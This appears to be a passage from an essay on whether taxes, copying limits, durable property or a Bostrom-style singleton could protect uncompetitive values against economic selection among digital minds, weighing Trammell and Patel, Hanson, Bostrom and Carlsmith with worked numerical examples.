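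Investors could also avoid a tax on capital by investing in another country. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She can put all her new investment in the other country without moving any factories. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or within a year at a 100 per cent return. They conclude that the tax would need international agreement, which would be harder to enforce if a country that stayed out soon outgrew the rest. Mowshowitz thinks powerful governments could enforce the tax on Earth through capital controls and pressure on smaller states, if the people who wanted the tax still controlled those governments.

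Sharing wealth equally would bring back an older kind of selection. Today, a couple with many children leaves each of them a smaller inheritance and spends less on each one's education. If the state guaranteed everyone a similar income, children in large families would no longer have this disadvantage, and Trammell and Patel think the future could then belong to people with the highest birth rates. Guaranteeing digital minds an equal income would be affordable only with a limit on copying, because they can multiply far faster than people.

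Hanson argues in his 1994 article for taxing copies instead of banning them. Without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay copying until some country allowed it, and even a world government might miss secret copies. Hardware would get cheaper during the delay, so the change would be more sudden when it came. A tax could compensate workers whose wages fell, while leaving total wealth higher than it would be without uploads. He warns that especially heavy taxes might provoke a revolt.

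But a tax on copies would not necessarily give the copies any slack. Without a tax, the wage of the cheaper contract lawyer falls to $15,000, which leaves each copy $5,000 after paying for its computer. With a tax of $20,000 per copy, investors would stop copying her when the wage fell to $35,000. There would be fewer copies, but each would still have $5,000 to spend. The revenue would go to other people, and Hanson concedes that many of them would be richer than the copies.

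A limit on the number of copies would have the same weakness if investors could trade the permits. They would bid up the price of a permit until it absorbed the whole difference between the wage and the lawyer's minimum. The copies would keep that difference only if each owned a permit to exist that it could not sell or borrow against. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) similarly argues that the wealthy can buy up everyone else's galaxies only if the law makes future claims to resources in space tradable, which it need not do.

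### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom argues that policies protecting uncompetitive values cannot last in a world of competing powers. A country that subsidises art and leisure grows more slowly than one that does not, so selection reappears among countries. Eventually the subsidising country becomes insignificant, abandons its policy or disappears. Only a singleton, a single power with no outside rival, could keep the policy forever.

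How quickly this happens depends on how much the country is protecting. Suppose the wealth of its efficient citizens would grow by 10 per cent a year and that of its leisurely citizens by 7 per cent. The government taxes the first group's wealth and gives the money to the second, so that both groups' wealth grows at the same rate. The table compares the country with an equally large rival in which everyone is efficient.

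| Wealth held by leisurely citizens | Tax on the others' wealth | Growth of the country | Years until it is half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% a year | 8.5% | 46 |
| 10% | 0.3% a year | 9.7% | 231 |
| 1% | 0.03% a year | 9.97% | 2,310 |

A country could therefore protect a small minority for centuries without any world power, and for longer if it could defend itself against a larger neighbour without spending much. Bostrom is right that the policy would eventually make the country lose its position, but that could take longer than most states have lasted. Digital minds would shorten that time. In an economy that grew 100 times as fast, with the same proportions, 231 years would become a little over two.

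Bostrom's singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced, so it need not be a world government. This breadth makes his claim less drastic, but also partly true by definition, because any agreement strong enough to end competition at the highest level would count as a singleton.

The measures differ in how much of the world has to take part:

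| Measure | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Secure title to land and energy; trusts that limit spending | One country that can defend itself |
| Subsidies for a small, less efficient minority | One country, at some cost to its growth |
| Heavy taxes on mobile capital | Most large economies, acting together |
| Limits or taxes on copying | Every country with many computers |
| A permanent ban on the most dangerous kinds of agent | A singleton |

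An agreement among many powers could cover the third and fourth rows for as long as its members could detect and punish cheating. It would become a singleton only if no member could leave and no outsider could grow strong enough to defy it.

Space would make enforcement much harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) observes that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so a central power could not rely on punishment afterwards. Safeguards would therefore have to be chosen before the probes leave. The paper proposes putting an AI system on every probe to watch the settlers. Bostrom suggests giving every settler a basic desire to obey the common law and to pass that desire on, and delaying settlement until this is reliable.

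### The dangers of ending competition

Carlsmith accepts that the best futures would probably require substantial control over competition, at least to stop agents that value only expansion. This might require powers to limit reproduction, technology, armies and settlement in space. He finds these powers frightening and compares using them to Cronus, in Greek myth, eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. People who propose such controls tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they might get a tyranny, or an incompetent monopoly that suppresses anything better than itself. Even a well-meaning authority might stop people from learning and experimenting. Carlsmith is also unsure that control is possible, since selection acts on ideas, firms and factions inside any government as well as on the agents it governs.

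Durable property could have a similar effect without any central authority. A rule that protects painters from bankruptcy would also protect rich families who do no work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a static society with a ruling caste that nobody can join, and objects to it even if everyone is comfortable.

Hanson goes further in *Earth: A Status Report*, a reply to Alexander's essay on Moloch, arguing that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy for systems that decay or destroy themselves. When a company or an empire becomes corrupt, a healthier rival can replace it, but a world government would have no rival. Its rulers might also forbid settlement of distant places they could not control. He adds that four billion years of competition have produced many lives worth living, and he can accept some further change in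 values. If his descendants lost interest in music because they communicated by text, he would not think preventing that was worth a desperate gamble. He would rather test solutions on a small scale and copy those that work.

His record of past competition is not enough to determine whether competition among digital minds would be as benign, because Bostrom's scenarios depend on copying and on detachable mental skills, which no earlier competitors had. But nobody has observed a world government, so Bostrom has no evidence that one would stay benevolent for thousands of years. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he does not recommend trying to create one now.

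A singleton with very few powers might avoid some of these dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could be a minimal structure and leave its inhabitants' lives mostly undisturbed. If it only taxed copying and banned agents that value nothing but expansion, countries, firms and cultures could still replace one another when they decayed. But to enforce even those two rules, it would have to know what was running on every large computer, and nobody outside it could remove it if it used that knowledge for something else.
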